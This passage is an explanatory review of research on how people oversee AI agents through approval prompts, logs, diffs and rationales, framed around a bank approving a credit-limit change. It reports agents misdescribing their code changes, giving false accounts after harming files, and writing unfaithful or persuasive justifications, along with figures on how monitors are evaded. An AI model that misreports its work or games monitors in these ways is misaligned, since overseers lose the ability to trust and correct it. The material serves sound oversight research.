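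### When bad proposals are rare

The experiment's rates would probably not hold if 1% of proposals were bad instead of 50%, because checkers who rarely see a bad proposal may refuse less often and so let a larger share of the bad ones through. Psychologists have studied this effect mostly in visual search, such as screening airport baggage or reading medical images. They separate a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the amount of evidence that person wants before raising an alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence, but their ability to tell the cases apart did not reliably change. In some of the experiments cited in the paper, the share of missed targets rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%, and false alarms usually fell.

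The same calculation works for approval screens. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the refusal rates for unsafe and sound proposals after converting both to standard normal scores. It was 1.26 for the short description and 1.77 for the ledger, so people using the ledger were better at telling unsafe proposals from sound ones. They were also more willing to refuse. The criterion, which is higher when people need more evidence before refusing, was 0.75 with the short description and 0.19 with the ledger.

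Suppose the ledger's users keep their sensitivity of 1.77, but their criterion drifts up to 1.0 (an illustrative value) after weeks of mostly sound proposals. They would then approve about 55% of bad proposals and refuse 3% of sound ones. In the 400-proposal day, that means 2.2 bad approvals and 12 needless refusals. Even with the better screen, the bank would be letting through as many bad actions as the table predicts for the worst one.

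How far checkers would drift is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Bank checkers rarely get such prompt feedback, which might protect them somewhat. But the students in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) got no feedback during the main task and still missed 51.1% of cancerous cells on average when 10% of the images showed one. They did know in advance how common such cells would be. Taking the majority verdict of seven people made the results worse, because most people were wrong about the rare cases. A bank that requires every approver to agree is better protected, since a single refusal stops the payment.

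A test by the AI company Anthropic more closely resembles an approval queue. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, and researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A checker using the ledger at the median pace would reach 50 proposals in less than half an hour.

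Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual prompts with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and the prompts resembled the two simpler screens more than the ledger. So the result is weak evidence about how well a consequence statement would work late in a long session. The statement's position directly above the buttons might help, since a tired reader will probably skip a log before skipping the last sentence on the screen. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend that future studies vary the share of bad proposals.

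### When the monitor is wrong

The volunteers saw consequence statements that the researchers assumed to be correct. In real use the monitor has to find the consequences itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested it separately on 120 violations and 120 sound actions. It detected 107 of the violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. On the sound actions, it raised 5 false alerts and returned 2 unknowns. It detected 95.0% of the local violations but only 86.2% of the cumulative ones, which are the cases that need a ledger.

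These figures also come from a test in which half the cases were violations. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, show how much that can flatter a detector. The share of alerts that are correct, called precision, depends on how common attacks are:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the share of cases that are attacks, TPR is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and FPR is the share of harmless cases that it flags. At an attack rate of 2%, one detector produced 12 false alerts for every true one, even though it ranked attacks above harmless sessions fairly well.

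The formula gives the ledger's monitor a precision of 18% when 1% of proposals are bad, compared with 95.5% in the test. Over the 400-proposal day, the monitor would raise 3.6 correct alerts and 16.5 false ones, plus about 7 unknowns. Its precision would still be higher than that of the volunteers with the ledger, who would be right in about 5% of their refusals under the same assumptions. The comparison is loose because the monitor and the volunteers faced different sets of cases, but it suggests leaving the clear violations to software.

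Hossain and colleagues tried this with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using the monitor as a gate that blocked violations and unknowns without asking anyone. Each model had 120 attacked runs, and the number that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The researchers suggest that a system could send unknowns to a person, with a statement of the missing evidence, instead of blocking them. Checkers would then see fewer proposals, and a larger share of them would need human judgment.

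The gate works only as well as the monitor's records. When the monitor lacked part of the event data, it caught 63.8% of cumulative violations, and blocking the unknowns cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. A bank whose agents work across several vendors' systems could easily have such gaps. An attack strategy designed to evade the monitor lowered detection to 75.0%. Detection fell furthest, to 20.0%, when the monitor lost its memory of earlier steps. Without the user's restriction to compare against, the monitor caught 37.5% and raised false alerts on 12.5% of sound actions, so generic warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for knowing what the user asked for.

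When the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer's screen shows no sign of it. Hossain and colleagues worry that a confident but wrong summary could produce the automation bias that the ledger is supposed to counter. Citibank's reviewers received such a summary in the maker's email, and none of them noticed the error. The links to supporting events are meant to guard against this, but they help only a reviewer who opens them and notices what is missing. The researchers therefore call for an experiment that gives people deliberately wrong or incomplete consequence statements and counts how many they catch.

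## Reading an agent's log or list of changes: evidence from software agents

Most of the evidence on how well people spot errors in an agent's records comes from agents that browse the web or write code. Reviewers usually see these agents' work as a diff, which shows what changed, or as a log, which lists the agent's steps in order, often with its stated reasons and screenshots.

Suppose a florist's shop asks its bank to raise its credit limit from $20,000 to $50,000. Bank policy caps the limit at the shop's average monthly sales over the last six months. The agent finds five monthly statements, with sales totalling $230,000, but can't find February's. It estimates February at $70,000 because of Valentine's Day, which brings the average to exactly $50,000. The shop's actual February sales were $40,000, so the policy allows only $45,000.

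The diff has one line, "Credit limit: $20,000 → $50,000", which is accurate but does not show the estimate. The log probably includes it, but the checker would have to find it among dozens of entries about opening files and looking up policy.

### Small errors in a long log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three Microsoft Research studies of how people read such logs. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

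The opening study had people run three tasks at once and step in when they wanted to. One task, adding a pizza to a restaurant's online cart, went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. In that attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the cart held three items and believed it, but the browser showed only two.

People did worse on the harder tasks. They ended up with a wrong list of tuna recipes in five of ten attempts and a wrong figure for the savings from annual aquarium passes in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, much as the bank's agent estimated February. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three found the correct answer. Another participant decided "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's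 official website.

The agent had estimated the ticket price during its recorded work, so a better display could have drawn attention to the estimate. But the log's entry about the cart was false, so the participant could have found that error only by looking at the cart. Likewise, if the bank's agent logs that it retrieved six statements when it retrieved five, the checker has to look in the bank's document archive to find the error.

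*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of the failed runs it examined, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. These figures don't measure how often a human reader would have spotted the contradiction. They suggest that a log is often worth searching, but that in more than a quarter of failures even a perfect reader would have found no contradiction.

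### A reasonable process taken as proof

Participants complained that the logs were long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps as linked boxes. A citation summary was a short text justifying the answer, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a check mark beside each one met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, used the summaries to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct.

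| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

The ranking is only suggestive, because each summary came with its own three tasks and the flowchart's errors may have been harder to find. The explanations people gave are more informative. Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's process. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

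This reasoning fails because the same steps can produce a right or wrong answer, depending on the inputs. A flowchart of the florist's request would run from statements to average to policy limit to proposal, whether February's figure came from a statement or a guess. Similarly, Citibank's Revlon screens showed the wash account whether or not the money was about to leave.

A list of steps can still expose a missing step. One participant correctly rejected an answer after noticing that the agent had never checked one of the criteria. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared a workflow diagram with an ordinary chat record. The diagram gave people a better understanding of what the agent had done and helped them with errors in the structure of the work, such as a missing connection between two steps. It gave little help with a CV in which the agent had mistaken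 a fictional place for a real European one.

For the florist's request, a specification could include the line "Assumption: February sales estimated at $70,000", which a checker could question in seconds. But the line would appear only if someone, or some program, recognised the estimate as an assumption. Microsoft's researchers wrote the summaries by hand and followed the agent's log even where it was false, so any requirement the log recorded as met got a check mark.

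### Faster and surer, but no better at catching errors

The researchers then combined the specification with the full log, linking each requirement and assumption to highlighted entries and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

The paper reports its results as effect sizes, which express a difference relative to how much individual results vary. Its measure is Hedges' g:

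g = J × (new mean − old mean) / standard deviation

J is a correction for small samples. People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the log, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the 41-second difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, which the correction brings to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. This scale lets readers compare effects on time with effects on confidence ratings, but it doesn't show whether 41 seconds matter to a bank.

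| | Ordinary log | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 | |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | |
| Time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

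The numbers of accepted answers are inferred from the paper's percentages and average ratings. By these numbers, the small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more right answers. They accepted 46% of the wrong answers with either interface, so a bank's rate of unsafe approvals would not have changed. People's confidence in their mistakes did change.

The researchers suspect the check marks contributed to this. As in the earlier summaries, a requirement got a green mark whenever the agent's log recorded it as met. The florist's packet might show one next to "six months of sales reviewed". A checker who feels sure of the proposal has less reason to ask the shop for its February statement, although the study did not measure whether confidence changes what people do. A bank could reserve green marks for facts its own systems have confirmed and label the rest as the agent's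 report.

With only 12 participants, all of these estimates are rough. The interval for speed runs from a large time saving to a slight delay, and the speed effect over all answers was only −0.29. The study can't rule out a large improvement in accuracy, and the interval for confidence barely excludes zero. The calculations for caught and missed errors treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people, which probably makes those intervals too narrow.

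The setting may also have hidden a benefit, because participants could use the browser freely and many did the task themselves, which would even out accuracy between the two interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

### Commands that hide their effects

Unlike an approval prompt, which comes before an action, a log describes what an agent has already done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, someone had suffered confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive. The rest described attacks that worked in a demonstration or weaknesses not yet shown to cause harm.

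The researchers counted user review as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the actions had run under automatic approval, so nobody reviewed them. In 31, a prompt showed a command but not its effect, so people couldn't have learned what they needed from the prompt. At least six reports fall into both groups.

In one of the paper's examples, a routine build command also reads the user's private login key because the project contains a malicious component. The equivalent at the bank would be a prompt to run "update_limit" for the florist, for a script that also switches off an alert for missed payments.

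*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Products that display diffs mostly do so for file edits. Users therefore get the least information about commands, even though a command can do almost anything.

The 290 reports can't show how often prompts mislead people, because they include only problems that somebody chose to publish. User review was also rarely the only cause of a problem. The model was a cause in 168 reports, and the software around it in 218. The agents' own accounts didn't make up for poor prompts either. Among the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, 68% describe it carrying on as if nothing had happened, and 11% describe it giving a false account.

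The researchers' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them. After a command runs, the system records which files it changed, and the user reviews those changes instead of the command. In eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staging area, where a user could still reject them.

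A bank could run the florist's update on a staged copy of the customer record in the same way. The diff would have two lines, one for the limit and one for the alert. The bank could discard the staged limit, but staging doesn't work for effects that leave the system, because the bank can't recall a wire or take back customer data that an outsider has seen.

### Approval fatigue

Many users turn on automatic approval because they face hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the underlying problem, approval fatigue, as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The company's test with planted dangerous commands showed that this fatigue affects users who keep answering the prompts as well as those who turn on automatic approval.

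Anthropic also reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. People may look harder at plans because they are rarer and easier to understand. But the gap doesn't prove that users approve prompts out of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for a different one.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. A bank therefore can't assume that someone who reviews loan files carefully will also review an agent's requests for access carefully.

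Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The survey relied on people's accounts of their own habits and can't show what caused them.

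One habit, inspecting diffs, was associated with closer scrutiny. Developers who did this were less likely to readily approve four types of action: reading secret files, accessing personal or regulated data, changing production settings, and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious people may also be more likely to read diffs.

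Software that learns from a checker's past approvals can make fatigue worse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may just have been tired. If a checker has approved 200 credit-limit increases in a row, the bank's software shouldn't let the next one through without approval on that basis. The bank should decide in its credit policy which increases can go through without a person.

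### What a diff proves

A diff drawn from the staged result shows what will change. In the florist's case, it would expose a limit of $500,000, the wrong customer's account or the disabled alert, but it wouldn't show whether $50,000 is the right limit. Jarmak (2026) makes this point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* about a website where agents submit all their work as diffs. Jarmak can inspect each change before it takes effect, but the diff is not evidence that the change is correct. An unverified change that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified.

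A diff also doesn't show what the agent read. If the agent opened another shop's statements while searching for February, the florist's diff would be the same. Asking the checker to approve sensitive reading separately would help only partly. In Yan's experiment, 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant read recent bank transactions, even though their task didn't require it.

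A diff helps a reviewer spot a false description of a change. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) classified cases in which an agent's description didn't match its code. Of these mismatches, 45.4% described changes the agent had never made, and another 22.0% left out significant changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally agree closely with their diffs.

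That general reliability may tempt reviewers to skip the diff. Suppose the bank's agent writes that it has raised the florist's limit and scheduled a review in six months, but the diff shows only the new limit. A checker who reads only the message approves the increase partly because of a safeguard, the review, that the agent never scheduled.

### Separating claims from checks

To find out whether $50,000 is right, the checker needs a test that the proposal could fail. Jarmak distinguishes such a test from an explanation, which only describes why an output might be right. Here the test is to recalculate average sales from the statements in the bank's archive. The proposal would fail immediately because February is missing.

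A passed test can mislead too. It covers only what somebody thought to test, and a test that the agent wrote may repeat the agent's mistake. For example, the agent could truthfully report that the limit passed a check against average sales, even though the average included the agent's own estimate for February. Some software reviewers already discount such evidence. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) quotes one who said, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

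Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, propose a summary that keeps an agent's claims apart from what its recorded checks show. Software would extract the summary from the log and cite the step behind every item. It would label the agent's reasoning as the agent's explanation. For each check, it would give the result, whether the agent wrote the check, and whether the agent changed it between runs. For the florist, such a summary might read:

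- Agent's explanation: six months of sales support a limit of $50,000.
- Recorded result: the agent retrieved five statements, and its search for February's returned nothing.
- Check: average sales are at least equal to the limit. Passed. The agent wrote this check and supplied the February figure.

The third item gives the checker a reason to look again despite a reassuring "passed". The software can confirm that a cited step exists and contains the quoted text, but the agent's conclusion from it may still be wrong. Estes and colleagues also list 11 things that code reviewers want to know and judge that a log fully covers only one of them, namely which agent, model and prompt produced the change. For most of the others, a person still has to interpret signals in the log.

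Estes and colleagues have not yet tested the design with reviewers. They plan to give reviewers the diff alone, the raw log or the extracted summary, and to measure mainly how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. Microsoft's linked interface did not change the number of such approvals, which stayed at 11 of 24. But its check marks repeated the agent's own account, which is the fault the Estes design is meant to remove.

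## Whether a written rationale persuades more than it should

The rationale is the part of the packet that the agent can word freely. For the florist, the agent might argue that six months of strong sales, with a peak around Valentine's Day, support a limit of $50,000. In several experiments on text like this, people followed an AI more often when it explained itself, whether it was right or wrong, but in one, explanations helped people catch its mistakes.

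### How far a rationale should move a checker

Suppose a rationale raises the legitimate approval rate and the unsafe approval rate by five percentage points each. In the imagined team that reviews 400 proposals a day, 4 of them bad, checkers would refuse about 20 fewer sound proposals a day and approve one extra bad proposal every five days. They would make more correct decisions without getting better at telling good proposals from bad, and the bank could have got the same result by telling them to refuse fewer proposals.

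If a rationale raises acceptance of right and wrong wire proposals equally, it prevents 99 needless refusals for each extra bad approval. At ten minutes per refusal, the bank saves 16.5 hours of staff time, which is worth less than an $18,400 wire to a forger, so the rationale does more harm than good.

How much a convincing rationale should reassure a checker depends on how often the agent would write one for a bad proposal. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

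odds that the proposal is sound, after reading = odds before × P(convincing rationale | sound) / P(convincing rationale | bad)

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) gives a rough idea of the last term. The researchers had language models explain a separate agent's actions, including 20 that were demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified 16 of the 20, and Gemini justified 19. The models cited correct figures but gave the mistakes sensible-sounding reasons, such as caution about cost or following the forecast.

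If a model writes a convincing rationale for every sound proposal and for 80% of bad ones, a convincing rationale raises the odds that a proposal is sound by a factor of 1.25. A checker who expected 1% of proposals to be bad should now expect 0.8%. The samples were small and the models are old, so a current agent might do better. A bank can measure how often its own agent writes convincing rationales for sound and bad proposals before deciding how much weight to give them.

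### Explanations that raised agreement

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in early experiments that seemed to show explanations improve decisions, the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it improved their scores. They ran new studies with 1,626 online workers and an AI about as accurate as the workers. The workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test.

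One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short argument by a human expert for the logic questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was correct, and didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the recommendation and confidence alone, and 88% when the AI also explained its answer.

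The book reviews were a partial exception, since explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less.

Language models can now write the explanations themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw a wrong answer from a model got the question right 21.8% of the time without an explanation and 17.2% of the time with one. When the wrong answer came with links to sources, accuracy was still lower with an explanation (23.1%) than without one (31.8%).

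Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how strongly the explanations were written to persuade. Their 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and judged either whether the person earned more than $108,000 a year or whether they would pass a class. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw a narrative in a neutral, persuasive or extreme style. For the extreme style, the researchers asked the model for "propaganda and logical fallacies".

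One narrative was about a 28-year-old manager who worked 28 hours a week, which might seem to make a high income less likely. The neutral version described the hours as short but added that executives often get bonuses and stock options. The persuasive version presented them as a possible sign of a high hourly wage. A bank's agent could treat a risk flag the same way by explaining that a new payee is normal for a growing business.

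The style of explanation had a small effect on how often people followed the prediction (F(3,312) = 3.15, p = 0.03). In follow-up tests between pairs of groups, only the neutral narrative clearly raised reliance over the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The persuasive narrative's effect was marginal (p < 0.09), and reliance declined with the extreme one. The evidence for increased reliance is therefore strongest for plain professional prose, the style a bank would probably choose for its agent.

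Accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.44). To find out why, Marusich and colleagues compared reliance on right and wrong predictions. It appeared to rise at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, which would cancel out the benefit of following the right ones. The paper shows this exploratory analysis only in a graph, so it is weaker evidence of indiscriminate persuasion than the overall rise in reliance.

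The researchers collected the model's text in March 2025, so the model was also old by the time the study appeared. They compared that text with output from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly similar differences between the three styles. But nobody tested the newer text on people, and the more accurate a model is, the more sense it makes to follow its predictions.

Explanations can improve people's scores just by persuading them to follow the AI more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, which means following an AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Explanations raised the rate from 61.8% to 63.9%, but people who saw them were no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed the AI more often, which improved the score because people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

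### A chatbot that promoted the worse fund

A larger effect appeared when people could talk to the AI about money. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units of play money on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

One fund was always better, whatever the market did. The final value is proportional to

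(payment − commission) × (1 − management fee)

and the market return multiplies both funds equally. Someone who pays in 45 units per period gets 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with fund A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with fund B, so A is better. For payments of 67 units or more, B is better.

The researchers picked one of the funds at random, and a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted it. In a second version, they presented the chatbot as the bank's own and told investors that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. Other investors got advice from people who would earn a commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

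| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the worse fund when the adviser promoted it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% (no promotion) | 36.3% (no promotion) |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 65.6% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 64.8% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 51.2% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 61.6% |

The neutral chatbot raised the choice of whichever fund it promoted, by almost 24 points for the better fund and about 29 points for the worse one. This meets the definition of harm above. Disclosing the bank's interest made no measurable difference, so a notice that the agent may be mistaken might not protect a checker either.

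The chatbot's advice also swayed people who tended to choose well on their own. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% picked fund B, the better fund for them, without advice, but only 47.9% did when the bank's chatbot promoted the other fund. Some who picked B without advice may have been right by luck, because its low management fee looks attractive.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of its recommendation, because no group saw a recommendation alone. Human advisers promoted the same funds with less success, which suggests that the wording mattered. The chatbot's advice also scored higher for persuasiveness, which statistically accounted for much of its advantage. But GPT-5 mini gave those scores, so the model was partly rating its own writing. The advantage over professional advisers was smaller, and for the worse fund it could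 be due to chance.

### Explanations that helped people catch errors

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on LSAT questions. Eighty science and engineering students, in four groups of 20, answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
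|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanations by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanations by experts | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each answer | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The model's explanations helped people respond better to both its right and wrong answers. Following the AI more often can't explain this, because someone who always followed it would have scored 60%. The 47.5% correction rate may understate how often people recognized a wrong answer, because students also had to pick the right answer from the other three choices, which a checker rejecting a bank action doesn't have to do.

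The researchers' instructions to the model may help explain the result. They asked it to write a sentence or two on how each answer option related to the question, so students who doubted the AI's choice could read about the other options. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had written an argument for each wrong option. An argument for a wrong answer could mislead a student where a description of that answer might not.

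Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and asked the model to explain only its top answer. In one study, 27 people saw the AI's answer first and then an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. In a second study, people who got written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant.

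Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal logic is easier to explain in words than shapes are. The different instructions are another possible reason, and the experiments don't separate the two. This matters to banks because an ordinary rationale gives the case for one action, as the explanations for the visual puzzles did for one answer. A rationale modeled on the LSAT notes would compare a $50,000 limit for the florist with a $45,000 limit and with waiting for February's statement.

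In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then revise their answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but on average across the models, 2.81% of decisions changed from right to wrong.

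The harm varied by model. GPT-5.1 led people to change a wrong answer to a right one in 25.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 2.4%. For a small open model that was right only half the time, the second figure was 6.6%. In one case, a patient had earwax but reported hearing well. A participant abandoned the correct answer because the AI had written that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss". That possibility sounded risky to ignore, but the AI had offered no evidence for it.

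Cheng and colleagues call this rhetorical misalignment, meaning that the way a model presents information leads people to worse decisions than the information itself warrants. Their human experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because no group saw the model's answer without the analysis. The net benefit also doesn't show that people judged the analyses well, because GPT-5.1 was right on 86.7% of its questions, far more often than the participants, so deferring to it would have helped them.

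Answering before they saw the model's answer may have protected people from its mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who had started with the right answer changed to a wrong one only 10.3% of the time. In the visual puzzles, people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer. An approval screen usually shows the agent's proposal before the checker has formed a view.

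### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offer a way to reconcile these results. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task itself, people have little reason to check rather than trust the AI. An explanation that makes checking much easier should reduce overreliance.

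Five studies tested this by asking 731 people to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested answers and was right 80% of the time. When it explained an answer, it showed its path through the maze, and the path for a wrong answer always crossed a wall.

Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which are slow to solve by hand, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than the answer alone, because people had to trace them through the maze themselves. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

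Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make a similar argument from earlier research. They tabulated 29 results and found only five in which explanations clearly helped people and an AI together do better than either alone. In all five, the explanation let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld classified the results themselves, already knowing the outcomes, so the table illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

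The newer experiments test the account better. It correctly predicts that Marusich's income narratives would not improve accuracy, because nothing in a paragraph about bonuses lets a reader check what a particular manager earns. The visual puzzles also fit the account, since a reader has to translate a verbal description back into shapes, as with the written directions for the maze.

The fund choice looks like a counterexample, but it is weak evidence about people with thousands of dollars at stake. Two multiplications would have exposed the chatbot's bad advice, and the chatbot usually discussed the fees. However, participants had to know which multiplications to do, and they had little to gain from doing them. Under the experiment's payment formula, someone investing 45 units would have lost less than 4 pence on average by choosing the worse fund. Participants didn't know the exact figure,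 but the small stakes help explain why so many accepted the advice.

The LSAT results are harder to interpret. Fok and Weld classify Bansal's explanations for these questions as unverifiable, yet Cohen's explanations for the same kind of question helped a great deal. Notes on every option might have made the options easier to compare, which would fit the theory. But Cohen and colleagues didn't measure how much effort checking took, and the theory can't be tested if explanations are judged easy to check only after they have worked. A proper test would measure how long people take to verify an answer with each kind of explanation, then use those times to predict which kinds reduce overreliance.

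For banks, the account has an uncomfortable implication about rare errors. In a simple version, checking is worthwhile when

chance that the AI is wrong × gain from catching the error > cost of checking

If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and the reward is 50 cents, checking a maze is worth up to 10 cents. If only 1% of proposals are bad, a checker would need a $10 reward per catch to have the same incentive. The bank may have far more than $10 at stake, but the checker shares in that only through consequences at work, such as praise or blame. So as agents improve, checking has to take less effort for people to keep doing it.

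The mazes were also unusually helpful because people could see the AI's mistake in the path itself. A checker can see the mistake in the florist's rationale only if the February figure is labeled as an estimate.

### Whether a rationale gives the agent's real reasons

A rationale can be entirely true and still leave out what led the agent to its proposal. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful account as one that identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how those factors combined. Logically correct reasoning can still be unfaithful, as when a person argues well for a decision they made from an ulterior motive.

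In the fund experiment, the researchers knew why the chatbot recommended the fund, because they had told it which one to promote. The chatbot argued mostly from the fees, although the same model picked the better fund 99% of the time when asked neutrally. An investor who read the argument would not have learned about the instruction. The experiment shows that a model can write such an argument on request, but not that a bank's agent would do so unprompted.

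Other researchers have tested for unprompted cases by adding a hint, such as a suggested answer, to a question and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In the work that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises, models trained to reason step by step acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, though they were still more faithful than models without such training. Studies of models' internal workings have also found unfaithful reasoning. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic found cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, when given an answer, made up a plausible chain of reasoning for it instead of reporting the computation it had used.

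*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the task requires it, but also that a model may keep writing long after reaching an answer. This suggests that what the florist's agent writes while working out an average is more likely to be faithful than the case for approval it writes later.

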